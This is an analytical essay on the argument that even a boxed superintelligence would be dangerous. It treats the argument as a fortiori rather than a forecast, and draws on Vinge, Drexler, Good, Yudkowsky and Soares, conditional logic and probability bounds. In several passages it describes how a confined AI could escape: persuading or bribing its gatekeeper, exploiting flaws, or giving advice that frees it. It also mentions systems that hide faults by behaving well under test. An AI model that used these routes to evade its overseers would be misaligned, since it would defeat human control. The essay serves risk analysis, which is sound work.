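# "Even a boxed superintelligence would be dangerous": an argument about risk and its reading as a forecast

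## What the argument says, and what it is accused of predicting

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since the 1990s, writers on AI risk have argued that such a system could be disastrous if its goals conflicted with human ones. In much of their work, they ask whether people outside would be safe if the system were confined to a secured computer with no network connection and could talk to only one person, through a text terminal.

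The AI industry took a very different path. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies soon gave such systems access to the web, email and other software. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), reported more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses, and listed browsing and computer use among the strengths of the company's model GPT-6 Astra.

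A reader who compares the older literature with those figures may well conclude that its writers expected machines to be sealed and were wrong. Whether they did expect this depends on the role the sealed machine played in their argument.

### The box and the gatekeeper

A boxed AI is one that its makers isolate so that it can affect the world only through a few restricted channels. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference article by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, lists measures that researchers have considered. The makers can deny the AI control of any machinery, limit its inputs and outputs, wipe its memory at intervals, or run it inside a virtual world where hostile intentions would show early. They can also build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

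A boxed AI is useful only if some channel to it stays open, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The AI would then be harmless, but it would cure no diseases and invent nothing, and its makers would have had no reason to build it. So a box worth building has somebody reading the output. This person, called the gatekeeper, talks to the AI and has the power to release it.

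A boxed superintelligence would be dangerous because it might get out. It could find a flaw in the hardware or software, or persuade its gatekeeper to release it, as Yudkowsky tried to show in a 2002 experiment with human players. Bloom and Multicore suggest that it could offer its liberator wealth and power, or claim that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It could also correctly predict a disaster and then say that it would have prevented the disaster if it had been free.

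A boxed superintelligence might also do harm without leaving the box, because the gatekeeper carries its work outside. People who ask it for a new technology will receive a design they cannot fully check and then build it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the more general point, and complain that people often think they are talking only about persuasion.

The argument depends on the AI being far more capable than the people guarding it. A chess program in a sealed room threatens nobody, and the danger is much less clear with a system slightly cleverer than its guards than with a superintelligence.

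### Arguing from the hardest case

An a fortiori argument proves a claim in the case least favourable to it and concludes that the claim holds all the more in easier cases. For example, an engineer can show that a bridge will hold a bicycle by driving a lorry across it. The engineer is not predicting that lorries will use the bridge, and the test is valid even if nothing heavier than a bicycle ever does.

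In the argument about AI, the box is the lorry. The claim is that a superintelligence would be dangerous, and the case least favourable to that claim is the one where its makers have cut it off from the world and posted a suspicious guard. If the danger survives there, it should survive in an AI with a web browser and a billion users. Written out, the argument is short:

1. A superintelligence whose goals conflict with human ones would be dangerous even if its makers isolated it.
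2. Removing the isolation, with all else equal, does not make it less dangerous.
3. So it would be dangerous whether or not its makers isolate it.

None of these lines depends on how likely isolation is, so the fact that companies did not isolate their AIs does not refute the argument. The next section makes this precise with a short probability calculation. Critics can still dispute line 1 by doubting that a boxed AI could do much harm, or line 2 by finding some way in which openness makes an AI safer. They can also deny that anyone will build a superintelligence at all.

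Yudkowsky used this form of argument in 2008, in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He wrote that a process much more powerful than its makers that does not share their values is very frightening, "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". Here the restriction is on what the AI wants, not on its physical connections, but the reasoning is the same. The inner quotation marks suggest that the harmless question-answerer was someone else's idea, which Yudkowsky accepted temporarily to argue that it would not help.

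### Granting, forecasting and recommending

Authors mention isolation for other purposes as well, and the differences are easiest to see in invented sentences.

- An author can grant isolation to an objector: "Suppose you are right, and the builders seal the machine in a vault with one guard. It would still find a use for the guard."
- An author can forecast it: "By 2040 every leading laboratory will keep its most capable systems in vaults, cut off from outside networks."
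- An author can recommend it: "No laboratory should connect such a system to an outside network until independent inspectors have approved it."

If the leading laboratories are selling their best systems to anyone with a credit card in 2040, the forecast was wrong, and its author should lose some credibility as a forecaster. The laboratories will have ignored the recommendation, but that doesn't show it was bad advice. Nor do the sales count against the granted assumption, because its author never claimed it was true. To weaken that author's argument, a critic would have to show that the guard could have kept the machine harmless.

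Tegmark (2023), a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, condensed past wisdom about powerful AI into a list of recommendations in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Developers should not teach it to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public interface that outside programmers can build on, or start an arms race. Tegmark then accused the industry of breaking every rule on the list. The same facts would count as a failed prediction if "don't connect it to the internet" were read as a forecast.

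A recommendation does imply some beliefs about the future. People seldom advise what is certain to happen anyway or what they think is impossible. An author who recommends a box probably thinks that developers might or might not use one, which is a much weaker belief than expecting them to.

Real texts are less clear-cut than invented examples. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the oracle at length as a serious proposal. They found most methods of control inadequate, but still concluded that developers should always use the physical ones, although these would not be enough for safety. The paper recommends these methods with heavy reservations and does not predict that developers will use them. Still, a reader of a technical paper on how to run a boxed AI could understandably think that its authors expected somebody to run one.

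Knowing who brought up the box helps show which use an author had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some fifteen years earlier, sceptics used to object that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom, and that its builders would surely confine it behind well-trained gatekeepers. If the exchange went like that, the forecast was the sceptics', and the reply that the AI would be dangerous even so was a concession. Bloom and Multicore's account is consistent with this, as they say people often propose boxing as a reason why even an unfriendly AI would do no harm. But Yudkowsky and Soares are one party to the dispute and were writing after companies had connected their systems to the internet, so texts from the time are better evidence than later recollections.

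Wording also helps to distinguish a forecast from an assumption. A forecaster usually gives a date or a probability, or at least writes "will", whereas "suppose" and "even if" suggest that the author is granting an assumption. But an author can convey an expectation without giving a number, by telling a story in which isolation simply happens as a step towards something else.

The most useful evidence of what an author expected is often what they wrote elsewhere about developers. Someone who holds that competition will push companies to release their systems can hardly expect those companies to keep them locked up for long. The date of a statement also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their page's title with "They won't." This was largely an observation in 2025, because companies were already connecting their systems to everything they could, but it would have been a good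 prediction in 2005.

### The forecast reading at its most plausible

On the forecast reading, "even if AI were isolated, it would be dangerous" means "developers will isolate AI". There is a better case for this reading than its apparent grammatical mistake suggests, and some of the material for that case comes from a writer who takes AI risk seriously.

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong after ChatGPT came out, lists developments its author failed to foresee. One is the wide release of early general-purpose AI, which may make boxing irrelevant. The essayist recalls that early discussions of AI risk included a whole step about whether a superhuman AI could escape and gain access to the internet. That step assumes the AI starts out isolated. To the essayist's knowledge, nobody had drawn attention to the possibility that companies would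 build more and more helpful tools and connect them to the internet for profit. People would discuss the dangers and set up safety tests, but release would remain the default. In that scenario, isolation would come last, if at all, and safety advocates would have to win it from companies already used to releasing their models.

The essayist thinks that people could have seen this with a little more effort. General AI turned out to be easier to build than AI that is superhuman across the board. Given that, it would be strange if profit-seeking companies did not routinely release each new model to the public. The essayist calls a world where they didn't "incongruent" and compares it to a pandemic in which the hospitals are full and people keep eating in restaurants as normal. The essayist concedes that it would be asking a lot to expect anyone to have described today's language models before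 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, and claims only that something like the ChatGPT moment became foreseeable between then and GPT-3 in 2020.

A critic can build on this by arguing that people who spent twenty years thinking about a technology, and put so much of their effort into the problem of isolated AI, presumably expected AI to be isolated. On this view, they were wrong about the first thing that happened, so they deserve less trust about what happens next. This is the most plausible version of the forecast reading. It infers the expectation from the emphasis, so it does not need anyone to have written "developers will isolate AI".

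But emphasis has other causes. Writers also dwell on an objection because people keep raising it. If sceptics kept proposing the box, their opponents would have written a lot about boxes whatever they thought companies would do. A commenter under the essay points to another possible cause. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. The commenter thinks Good used the idea because it fits nicely into a syllogism, not because it was plausible. A superintelligence in a box may have had the same appeal, since it makes for a clean argument. People who like clean arguments can neglect likelier but messier futures without believing anything false about them.

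That is closer to the essayist's complaint, which is that people left a scenario out, not that they predicted its opposite. Another reply disputes even the omission, citing a 2015 survey that had discussed the financial pressure to deploy AI. The essayist also doesn't draw the critic's conclusion. The essayist argues that if people had seen the scenario earlier, the case for AI risk would have looked slightly more robust, and work could have started sooner on safety tests that could trigger an industry-wide slowdown. One would expect this if the box had been the hard case all along.

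A defender of the early writers might also argue that the supposed forecast was about superintelligence, and the chatbots that companies first connected to the internet were not superintelligent. Even if somebody made the forecast, then, it may not have failed, because developers may still isolate their systems once those systems become frightening enough. This is possible, but the essayist's point about habit counts against it. Companies formed a culture of release while their models were fairly harmless, and such a culture is hard to reverse as the models grow stronger. What they did with weaker systems is decent evidence, though not proof, of what they will do with stronger ones, so the argument only slightly helps an author who really did predict isolation.

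Whether the accusation is right depends on what particular people wrote. The question in each of the seven cases below, which date from 1993 to 2026, is whether the author assumed isolation for the sake of argument, forecast it or recommended it.

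## Why the conclusion does not depend on whether developers isolate AI

People who argue a fortiori usually leave most of their argument unstated. In *Arguing a fortiori*, the legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida (2017) gives the example of a remark about a friend: "He does not touch cider; he will certainly refuse whisky." The listener has to work out that the friend objects to drinks above a certain alcoholic strength, that cider is already too strong for him, and that whisky is stronger than cider. With those premises, the conclusion follows by ordinary deduction.

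Cider plays the same role in the remark as the boxed AI does in the argument about superintelligence, and the remark holds just as well at a party where nobody is serving cider.

### The premises

The three-line argument about AI has six steps when set out in the same way. "Superintelligence" here means a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human goals.

1. There is some level of danger that people should not accept.
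2. An isolated superintelligence would reach that level.
3. The same superintelligence without the isolation would be at least as dangerous.
4. So a superintelligence without the isolation would reach that level too (from 2 and 3).
5. Developers who build a superintelligence will either isolate it or not.
6. So it would be unacceptably dangerous whichever they do (from 2, 4 and 5).

Only step 5 mentions what developers will do, and it is true whatever they do. Step 3, the monotonicity premise, assumes that all else is equal.

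According to d'Almeida, people argue this way because it spares them a judgement they cannot make directly. Someone can be sure that the friend will refuse whisky without knowing how strong whisky is or exactly where he draws the line. Similarly, nobody can measure how dangerous a superintelligence with internet access would be, and people disagree about how much danger is too much. The conclusion still follows if the isolated system is too dangerous and the open one is no safer.

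Somebody still has to establish step 2. Lawyers can often take the matching premise from an earlier judgment, or the other side may grant it. Writers on AI risk could not rely on either, because the sceptics who proposed the box thought it would work. The writers could grant that AI would be boxed, but they then had to argue for step 2 at length, which helps to explain why so much of their work is about boxes.

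The conclusion can't be stronger than the comparison it starts from. In *In re Besterman*, an English inheritance case reported in 1983, a widow's lawyer suggested that £350,000 would have been right for her after a divorce and that she was entitled, a fortiori, to £450,000 after her husband's death. The court refused to accept that she must be entitled to more. D'Almeida agrees, because this kind of reasoning could justify the same sum, but the extra £100,000 needed a separate argument. Likewise, if a boxed superintelligence is dangerous, an open one is at least as dangerous, but how much more dangerous it is remains a separate question.

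### What "even if" adds

In 1947, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used the term "semifactual" for sentences like "Even if someone had scratched the match, it would not have lit." The "if" part is false, because nobody scratched the match, and the main clause is true. In Goodman's view, people use such sentences to deny that the "if" part would have made a difference. "AI would have been dangerous even if companies had isolated it" has the same form. Someone who says this assumes that companies did not isolate AI, which is the opposite of forecasting that they will.

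The older texts are mostly about the future, so the "if" part is still open. Jonathan Bennett's *'Even if. . .'* (1982), which he later reworked as a book chapter, explains "even" and "if" separately. On his account, "even" does not affect whether a sentence is true. "Even the children laughed at him" is true as long as the children laughed at him. The word adds a contrast with something less surprising that speaker and listener already have in mind, perhaps that the adults laughed, and puts the two on a scale. Vidal's *A Compositional Semantics for 'Even If' Conditionals* (2017) also uses a scale to explain "even".

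If Bennett is right, "even if AI were isolated, it would be dangerous" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "if AI were isolated, it would be dangerous". The word "even" adds the presumption that danger from an isolated AI is more surprising than danger from an open one. This is close to the monotonicity premise, but the sentence gives no argument for it, so a reader who agrees with the sentence can accept step 3 without noticing.

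In a stock example from this literature, an employer will fire a man if she has any reason to think that he is not a teetotaller, so "even if he were to drink just a little, she would fire him". Bennett thinks "if he were to drink even just a little" would be clearer. The sentence contrasts a little drink with larger amounts, and nobody would take it as a prediction that the man is about to drink. Similarly, a writer who supposes that an AI has even just a text terminal chooses a small amount of access in order to contrast it with larger amounts.

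An "even if" sentence does not always imply its main clause. John Pollock, an earlier writer on the subject, thought that such sentences normally do, and Bennett's 1982 paper tried to preserve this for some of them. In the revised version, Bennett called that an error. He imagines an actor whose employer has forbidden him to play Hamlet. If he defied her, she would fire him even if he performed perfectly. This does not imply that she will fire him, because he may well obey her. Likewise, "even if it were isolated, it would be dangerous" cannot establish on its own that an open AI is dangerous, so step 3 needs a separate argument.

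Writers often add "still" to "even if" sentences. Bennett observes that people use it when someone might have thought the "if" clause would make the main clause false. We might say "Even if the dam were weakened, the village would still be safe" to someone worried about the dam. Likewise, we might say "Even if AI were isolated, it would still be dangerous" to someone who expects isolation to make it safe. This is only mild evidence that the idea of isolating AI came from the argument's opponents, since authors also answer objections that nobody has made.

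### A floor under the risk

A little probability theory makes the argument exact. Suppose that somebody has built a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human ones. Let B mean that its developers isolate it, and H that it causes a catastrophe. P(H|B) is the probability of a catastrophe given isolation, and P(H|not B) is the probability without it. The overall probability is then an average of the two, weighted by how likely isolation is:

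P(H) = P(B) × P(H|B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(H|not B)

Subtracting P(H|B) from both sides and tidying up gives:

P(H) − P(H|B) = (1 − P(B)) × (P(H|not B) − P(H|B))

The first bracket on the right is never negative, because no probability exceeds 1. The second is not negative either, provided that an open system is at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as an isolated one. So the overall risk, P(H), is at least as high as the risk from a boxed superintelligence, P(H|B), whatever the value of P(B).

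Take some invented numbers, with a 0.3 probability of catastrophe if developers isolate the system and 0.6 if they don't.

| Probability of isolation, P(B) | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe, P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.6 | 0.585 |

The estimated risk never falls below 0.3, and it rises as isolation becomes less likely. A writer in 2005 who believed that developers would almost certainly use a box, and who put P(B) at 0.9, would have estimated the risk at 0.33. If the writer then spent twenty years watching companies connect their systems widely and cut P(B) to 0.05, the estimate would rise to 0.585. The mistaken forecast would have made the original estimate too low. If a critic shows that the early writers expected isolation, that is therefore a reason to worry more than they did.

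By contrast, a sceptic who trusts boxing does rely on a forecast that developers will isolate AI. Suppose the sceptic accepts a risk of 0.6 from an open superintelligence, puts the risk from a boxed one at only 0.01, and is 90% sure that developers will box it. The overall risk is then about 0.07. If P(B), the probability of boxing, is 0.05 instead, the overall risk is about 0.57.

A lower bound on risk can be too low to be useful. If a boxed superintelligence had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the bound would establish only that the overall risk is at least one in a thousand. A good case against step 2 can therefore seriously weaken the argument. But it does not show that an open superintelligence is safe, and developers who are not using boxes need to know the risk from an open one.

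The table also changes P(B) while keeping the other two numbers fixed. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001, revised 2025) supports doing this. Travellers think there is a 0.2 chance that the road will be impassable if it snows. New forecasts then lower the chance of snow from 0.5 to 0.25, but this gives the travellers no reason to revise the 0.2. In general, a conditional probability doesn't change when only the probability of its "if" part changes.

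Real news seldom changes only one estimate, though. When companies put their models on the internet, observers learned that P(B) was lower than some had thought. They may also have learned that developers are careless, which would justify raising both of the other numbers, or that the developers judged these models to be harmless. In either case, observers have to redo the whole calculation, and the bound will hold for the new numbers if the monotonicity premise also holds for them.

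### When openness could make an AI safer

Premises like the monotonicity premise sometimes fail, though this one seems very obvious, since an AI with a network connection can do everything it could do without one. D'Almeida discusses an old insurance case about petrol in the hold of a wooden ship, the *Elmir Roberts*. Much of the evidence at the trial suggested that whatever made petrol dangerous on an iron ship applied even more strongly to a wooden one. On appeal, Lord Justice Younger disagreed. An iron ship without petrol might survive a fire, so petrol made a real difference to its risk. The wooden ship was carrying its own fuel oil and 600 tons of staves, and a serious fire would have destroyed it before the flames reached the petrol drums. Petrol therefore added less to the risk on the wooden ship.

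The a fortiori argument in effect ranked the ships by how badly petrol and fire would go together, when it should have ranked them by how much danger the petrol added. With AI, the relevant scale is the probability of catastrophe, although the obvious one is how many ways the system has to do harm. An open system certainly has more ways to do harm, but openness might make catastrophe less likely by some other route.

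The bound fails if an open superintelligence is less dangerous than a boxed one, most likely because people learn from open use. Suppose that customers run into an AI's faults while the faults are still small, and developers repair them, so that the risk from an open superintelligence, P(H|not B), is only 0.2, while the risk from a boxed one, P(H|B), stays at 0.3. Then a P(B) of 0.9 gives an overall risk of 0.29, 0.5 gives 0.25, and 0.05 gives 0.205. All of these are below the bound of 0.3, and the overall risk falls as isolation becomes rarer. But it always lies between the two conditional risks, so it can't fall below 0.2. To reach a reassuring answer, a critic has to argue that the risk from an open superintelligence is small, not just smaller than the risk from a boxed one.

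OpenAI made this kind of case for its own releases in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which argued for deploying a series of increasingly powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). People and institutions would then have time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were fairly low, and developers would learn and correct their mistakes quickly. One aim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, was to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A developer who kept every system sealed until the most powerful one was ready would face such a scenario.

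OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* puts the point more bluntly, saying that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This directly challenges the monotonicity premise, but the challenge is itself conditional. OpenAI compares the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected AI to advance in a sudden leap thought the release harmed safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

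OpenAI's case for gradual release is a good one for weak systems, because millions of users will try things that no test team thought of, and most of what goes wrong can be put right. But step 3 compares two versions of one superintelligence, with everything else equal, including what its developers have already learned. A developer could release ten weak models, learn from the faults of each, and still isolate the superintelligence that follows. So gradual release can be a better policy than isolating every system from the start, even if releasing the last and strongest one makes it no safer.

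The objection applies to the bound itself when B stands for a whole policy of isolation, from the early models onwards. Much then depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A weak system tends to misbehave clumsily, and people notice. A much more capable one might recognise a test and behave well until it no longer had to, so a repair that seemed to work on its predecessors might only have removed the visible symptoms. People can also check a weak system's work, but they could not check a design that none of them understood. Finally, a catastrophe would leave nobody in a position to correct the mistake, whereas a weak system's failures can be corrected afterwards.

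The best argument for OpenAI's position is that, with continuous progress, developers only have to apply what they learned from studying one model's faults to a slightly stronger model. That helps if the faults also change gradually, but much less if systems at some point become able to hide their faults, because the step at which this happens may look like all the others.

Invented numbers give a rough idea of how much confidence the objection requires. Suppose the risk from an open superintelligence is 0.2 if the lessons carry over and 0.6 if they do not, while the boxed risk is 0.3 either way. If t is the probability that they carry over, the open risk is 0.6 − 0.4t, which is below 0.3 only when t is greater than 0.75. Other numbers would move the threshold, but someone who rejects the monotonicity premise on these grounds generally needs to be fairly confident that the lessons carry over.

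Developers can also release a system gradually. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and published a smaller one, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now regards this as excessive caution. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of learning step by step. If Brundage is right, developers can learn much of what a release would teach them while keeping some restrictions. The monotonicity premise might then fail for the first small steps out of the box but hold for later ones, when developers have less left to learn and the potential harm is greater.

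OpenAI itself does not seem to think that release will always teach people enough in time. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI wants the world to be able to slow frontier development when necessary so that safety and alignment can keep pace, which would be unnecessary if people were certain to learn enough in time.

### Why the comparison must be causal

Another mistake is to test the monotonicity premise by comparing the systems that developers isolated with the ones they left open. Suppose there are 100 AI systems. Twenty are dangerous, each with a 0.5 chance of doing serious harm if open and 0.25 if isolated. The other eighty are mild, with chances of 0.1 and 0.05. Isolation halves the risk from every system.

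Suppose that developers isolate the twenty dangerous systems and leave the rest open. The isolated systems do harm at a rate of 0.25 and the open ones at 0.10. Anyone who compared only these rates would wrongly conclude that isolation makes AI two and a half times as harmful. Hospital death rates can mislead in the same way, since patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards.

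In this example, the bound fails if P(H|B) and P(H|not B) are simply the observed rates. The developers should expect 5 harmful systems among the twenty isolated ones and 8 among the other eighty, for an overall rate of 0.13. This is well below the 0.25 for isolated systems, which is not a floor for all 100 because the isolated systems are an unusually dangerous group.

The comparison that matters is between the same systems under different treatment.

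| What developers do | Harm expected from the 20 dangerous systems | Harm expected from the 80 mild systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate all of them | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Isolate only the dangerous ones | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Isolate none of them | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Expected harm here cannot fall below 9, its value if developers isolated every system. If isolation never makes a system more harmful, then each system is at least as risky under its actual treatment as it would be in a box, so the total is at least as large as it would be with every system boxed. The monotonicity premise therefore has to be causal, meaning that it concerns what isolation does to a given system. The bound then holds whichever systems developers isolate and for whatever reason, even if they isolate only those they fear most.

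People who are trying to be reassuring can make the same mistake. If the models that companies have released do little harm, openness may be safe, or the companies may have released the mild ones. We can't tell which from the harm rate among released models.

### Scoring a claim whose "if" never came true

Suppose an author wrote that a superintelligence would be dangerous even if its developers isolated it, and developers never isolate one. Conditional bets suggest that this would not make the author wrong. *Betting on conditionals* (Politzer, Over and Baratgin, 2010) describes a bet about a chip drawn at random from a collection in two shapes and two colours. Mary bets Peter one euro that if the chip is square, it is black. She wins if it is square and black, and loses if it is square and the other colour. If it isn't square, the bet is off and she gets her euro back.

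Mary's bet was still a good one, even though the chip drawn wasn't square. Three-quarters of the square chips were black, so at even money the bet was worth about 29 cents to her on average. When Politzer and colleagues asked people to judge such cases, most chose "void" when the "if" part was false, both for bets and for ordinary conditional statements.

Anyone who makes the claim about isolation is in Mary's position. If developers build a superintelligence and do not isolate it, the bet is off, and they get neither credit nor blame for the claim. The bet stays open until somebody builds a superintelligence, so the release of ChatGPT did not settle it.

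Logic textbooks define a simpler "if", on which a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Under that rule, if no superintelligence is ever isolated, the claim that an isolated one would be dangerous counts as true, but so does the opposing claim that it would be harmless. The rule therefore can't settle the disagreement. It also makes a conditional more probable as its "if" part becomes less likely. In the example of the snowy road, "if it snows, the road will be impassable" has a probability of 0.6 when the chance of snow is 0.5, and 0.8 when the chance of snow falls to 0.25.

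A void bet can still be criticized, because other evidence can show whether it was a good one. So an author can't escape criticism by putting an "if" in front of every claim, as a critic of the void rule might fear. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person warns a friend, "If you go in you will get hurt." The friend stays outside, and then the roof collapses. The warning was obviously right, even though the friend never went in. If an engineer had instead inspected the roof and found it sound, the warning would have looked foolish, also without anyone going in.

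The AI equivalent of inspecting the roof is to deliberately put weaker systems in restricted environments and see what they do. Escapes from test sandboxes in 2026 are evidence of this kind, and a long run of failed escape attempts would be too. This evidence applies only imperfectly to a superintelligence, for much the same reasons that the lessons of gradual release are uncertain.

An author who also wrote that developers would isolate their systems has made a second, unconditional prediction, which readers should score separately. If developers keep connecting their systems to the internet right up to superintelligence, the second prediction is wrong. The first, that a boxed superintelligence would be dangerous, cannot be scored either way, however much harm the connected systems do.

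## Vernor Vinge against Eric Drexler, 1993

In March 1993 NASA's Lewis Research Center held a two-day symposium on speculative technology in Westlake, Ohio. According to the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. One of the four they chose was Vernor Vinge of San Diego State University, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote well-known science fiction.

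*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is the earliest of the seven cases. Vinge argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity. In a section on whether people could avoid it, he spent two paragraphs on keeping such a mind under control, an idea he introduced as somebody else's.

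### What Drexler had proposed

Vinge was arguing against Eric Drexler, an engineer known for popularising nanotechnology. By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would arrive soon and would threaten the human status quo. But he thought people could confine them physically or with rules, examine their results and use them safely.

The strategy chapter of *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) proposes a roughly similar plan, but for sealing up a different technology. Drexler was worried about assemblers, hypothetical microscopic machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He thought attempts to stop research on assemblers or AI would fail, because every small step would bring medical, military and economic benefits, and no inspector could be sure that a hacker in a basement wasn't close to a breakthrough. He therefore wanted the democracies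 to keep their lead and use it to proceed carefully. They would develop the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, limit what the machines could do and keep the details secret. That would give them time to build "active shields", automated defences that protect without threatening anyone.

For AI, Drexler suggested instead, at the end of the previous chapter, that AI systems could control other AI systems, taking as a sign of this the way institutions keep other institutions in check.

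Vinge gave no page number for the confinement proposal, so he may have had another passage in mind, or he may have applied to minds the sealed laboratory that Drexler proposed for assemblers. In either case, Vinge's essay introduced isolation as an opponent's safety measure, not as a forecast. Drexler wrote that the leading powers "will be able to" use sealed laboratories and urged them to do so, but he did not forecast that they would.

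### Good's docile machine

Vinge described Drexler's proposal as I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". Good (1966) had written that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it cooperative.

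Some years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had treated control as a matter of aims. He wrote that the machines would determine whether the outcome was a utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In both passages Good relied on the machine's character, whereas boxing is a precaution for people who are unsure of it.

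Good said that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile. An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote his sentence often leave out this condition. Without it, the sentence reads as a forecast about any ultraintelligent machine.

Vinge quoted Good's sentence in full but complained that Good had not followed up the most disturbing consequences. He thought such a machine would be no more a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

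### The prisoner in the house

Vinge replied to Drexler that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked his audience to imagine being confined at home with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

At that ratio, one day outside is a million days inside, or about 2,700 years. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a more cautious figure of at least 10,000 times human speed for a machine superintelligence. The table shows both.

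| Time outside | Time inside at 1,000,000 times | Time inside at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1.9 years | 7 days |
| One hour | 114 years | 1.1 years |
| One day | 2,700 years | 27 years |
| Three weeks | 57,000 years | 575 years |

Vinge's "period of years" is very short for the guards. Five years of the prisoner's planning take about two and a half minutes of the guards' time, and a guard who leaves for five minutes gives the prisoner nine and a half years alone. At the speed in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, five years of planning would take a little over four hours of the guards' time, so the example still works with a prisoner a hundred times slower than Vinge's.

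Drexler's plan, as Vinge reported it, was to examine the machine's results and use them, so those results had to reach people outside. The prisoner could therefore escape by giving "helpful advice", if its masters carried out a suggestion whose consequences they didn't understand. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), his magazine revision from later that year, Vinge wrote only that the prisoner could find "a way to escape". The original wording makes the better argument because it applies even when the locks are perfect.

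It also applies to a calculation of Drexler's. He imagined automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than human engineers. If the leading power used them for one year, it could base its active shields on a million years' worth of engineering. But people would have to check the designs. Suppose they can check engineering work a hundred times faster than they can produce it. Checking a million years' worth would then take one person 10,000 years, or a team of a thousand ten years. A power in a hurry would probably build much of it unchecked.

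### Why Vinge used the weaker kind of superintelligence

Vinge called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from a human one in quality as well as speed, though he found it hard to say exactly how. He gave the example of running a dog's mind at very high speed. A thousand years of living as a dog would probably produce no human insight, but cleverly rewiring the mind first might change the result.

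The prisoner in the house is weakly superhuman. Vinge didn't give a reason for this choice, but it may be partly that listeners can imagine being a fast human but not a mind beyond their understanding. The choice also makes his case harder to prove, because a weakly superhuman mind should be easier to confine. Vinge granted Drexler the box and argued from the weaker kind, though he thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. If a box cannot hold a fast human, it should not hold something that is both fast and cleverer.

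Vinge allowed that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Elsewhere in the essay he set a lower limit, writing that a mind of fixed capacity would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which is a day or two for its guards. Neither limit would protect them much, because the mind needs only years of its own time, and the guards could still read its advice after it had worn out.

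### What speed does not give a prisoner

Speed gives the prisoner more time to think about each message, but it does not bring more messages. A guard who answers every five minutes through an eight-hour day sends 96 of them. The prisoner can spend nine and a half years studying each one and planning its reply, but it receives no more information than a slow prisoner would. Speed doesn't make experiments run faster either, so if the prisoner asks for a chemical test that takes an hour, it waits 114 years for the result. If the house has no channel to the outside, 2,700 years of thought help the prisoner no more than an afternoon of thought would.

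The dog example is a difficulty for Vinge as well. If a thousand years of dog life never produce a human insight, then thousands of years of human thought might never produce an escape that requires more than human intelligence. One can answer that the prisoner only has to outwit people, who designed the house with human minds and had much less time. Most real prisoners with life sentences never get out despite having decades to think, but their guards have the same decades to search the cells and mend the fence, while the guards in Vinge's example have minutes.

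Drexler's remark about AI systems controlling AI systems suggests that a boxed superintelligence could be watched by other machines that think as fast as it does, which would remove its advantage in speed. Vinge did not discuss this proposal. The drawback is that people would have to trust the watchers, which would be superhuman in the same sense as the system they watch. A machine that watches might be easier to make safe than one that invents, but that would need a separate argument.

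The biggest gap in the analogy is that it doesn't explain why the machine would want to leave. Vinge told his listeners to imagine themselves in the house, and a person locked in a house wants to get out. Thinking quickly doesn't produce that wish. A machine with the aim that Good wanted to give it might spend its 2,700 years on the problem it had been set. So the example assumes that the machine's goals conflict with those of its masters, which is the condition in line 1 of the argument. Vinge's comparison with rabbits and robins makes obedience look unlikely, but it doesn't explain what the machine would want instead.

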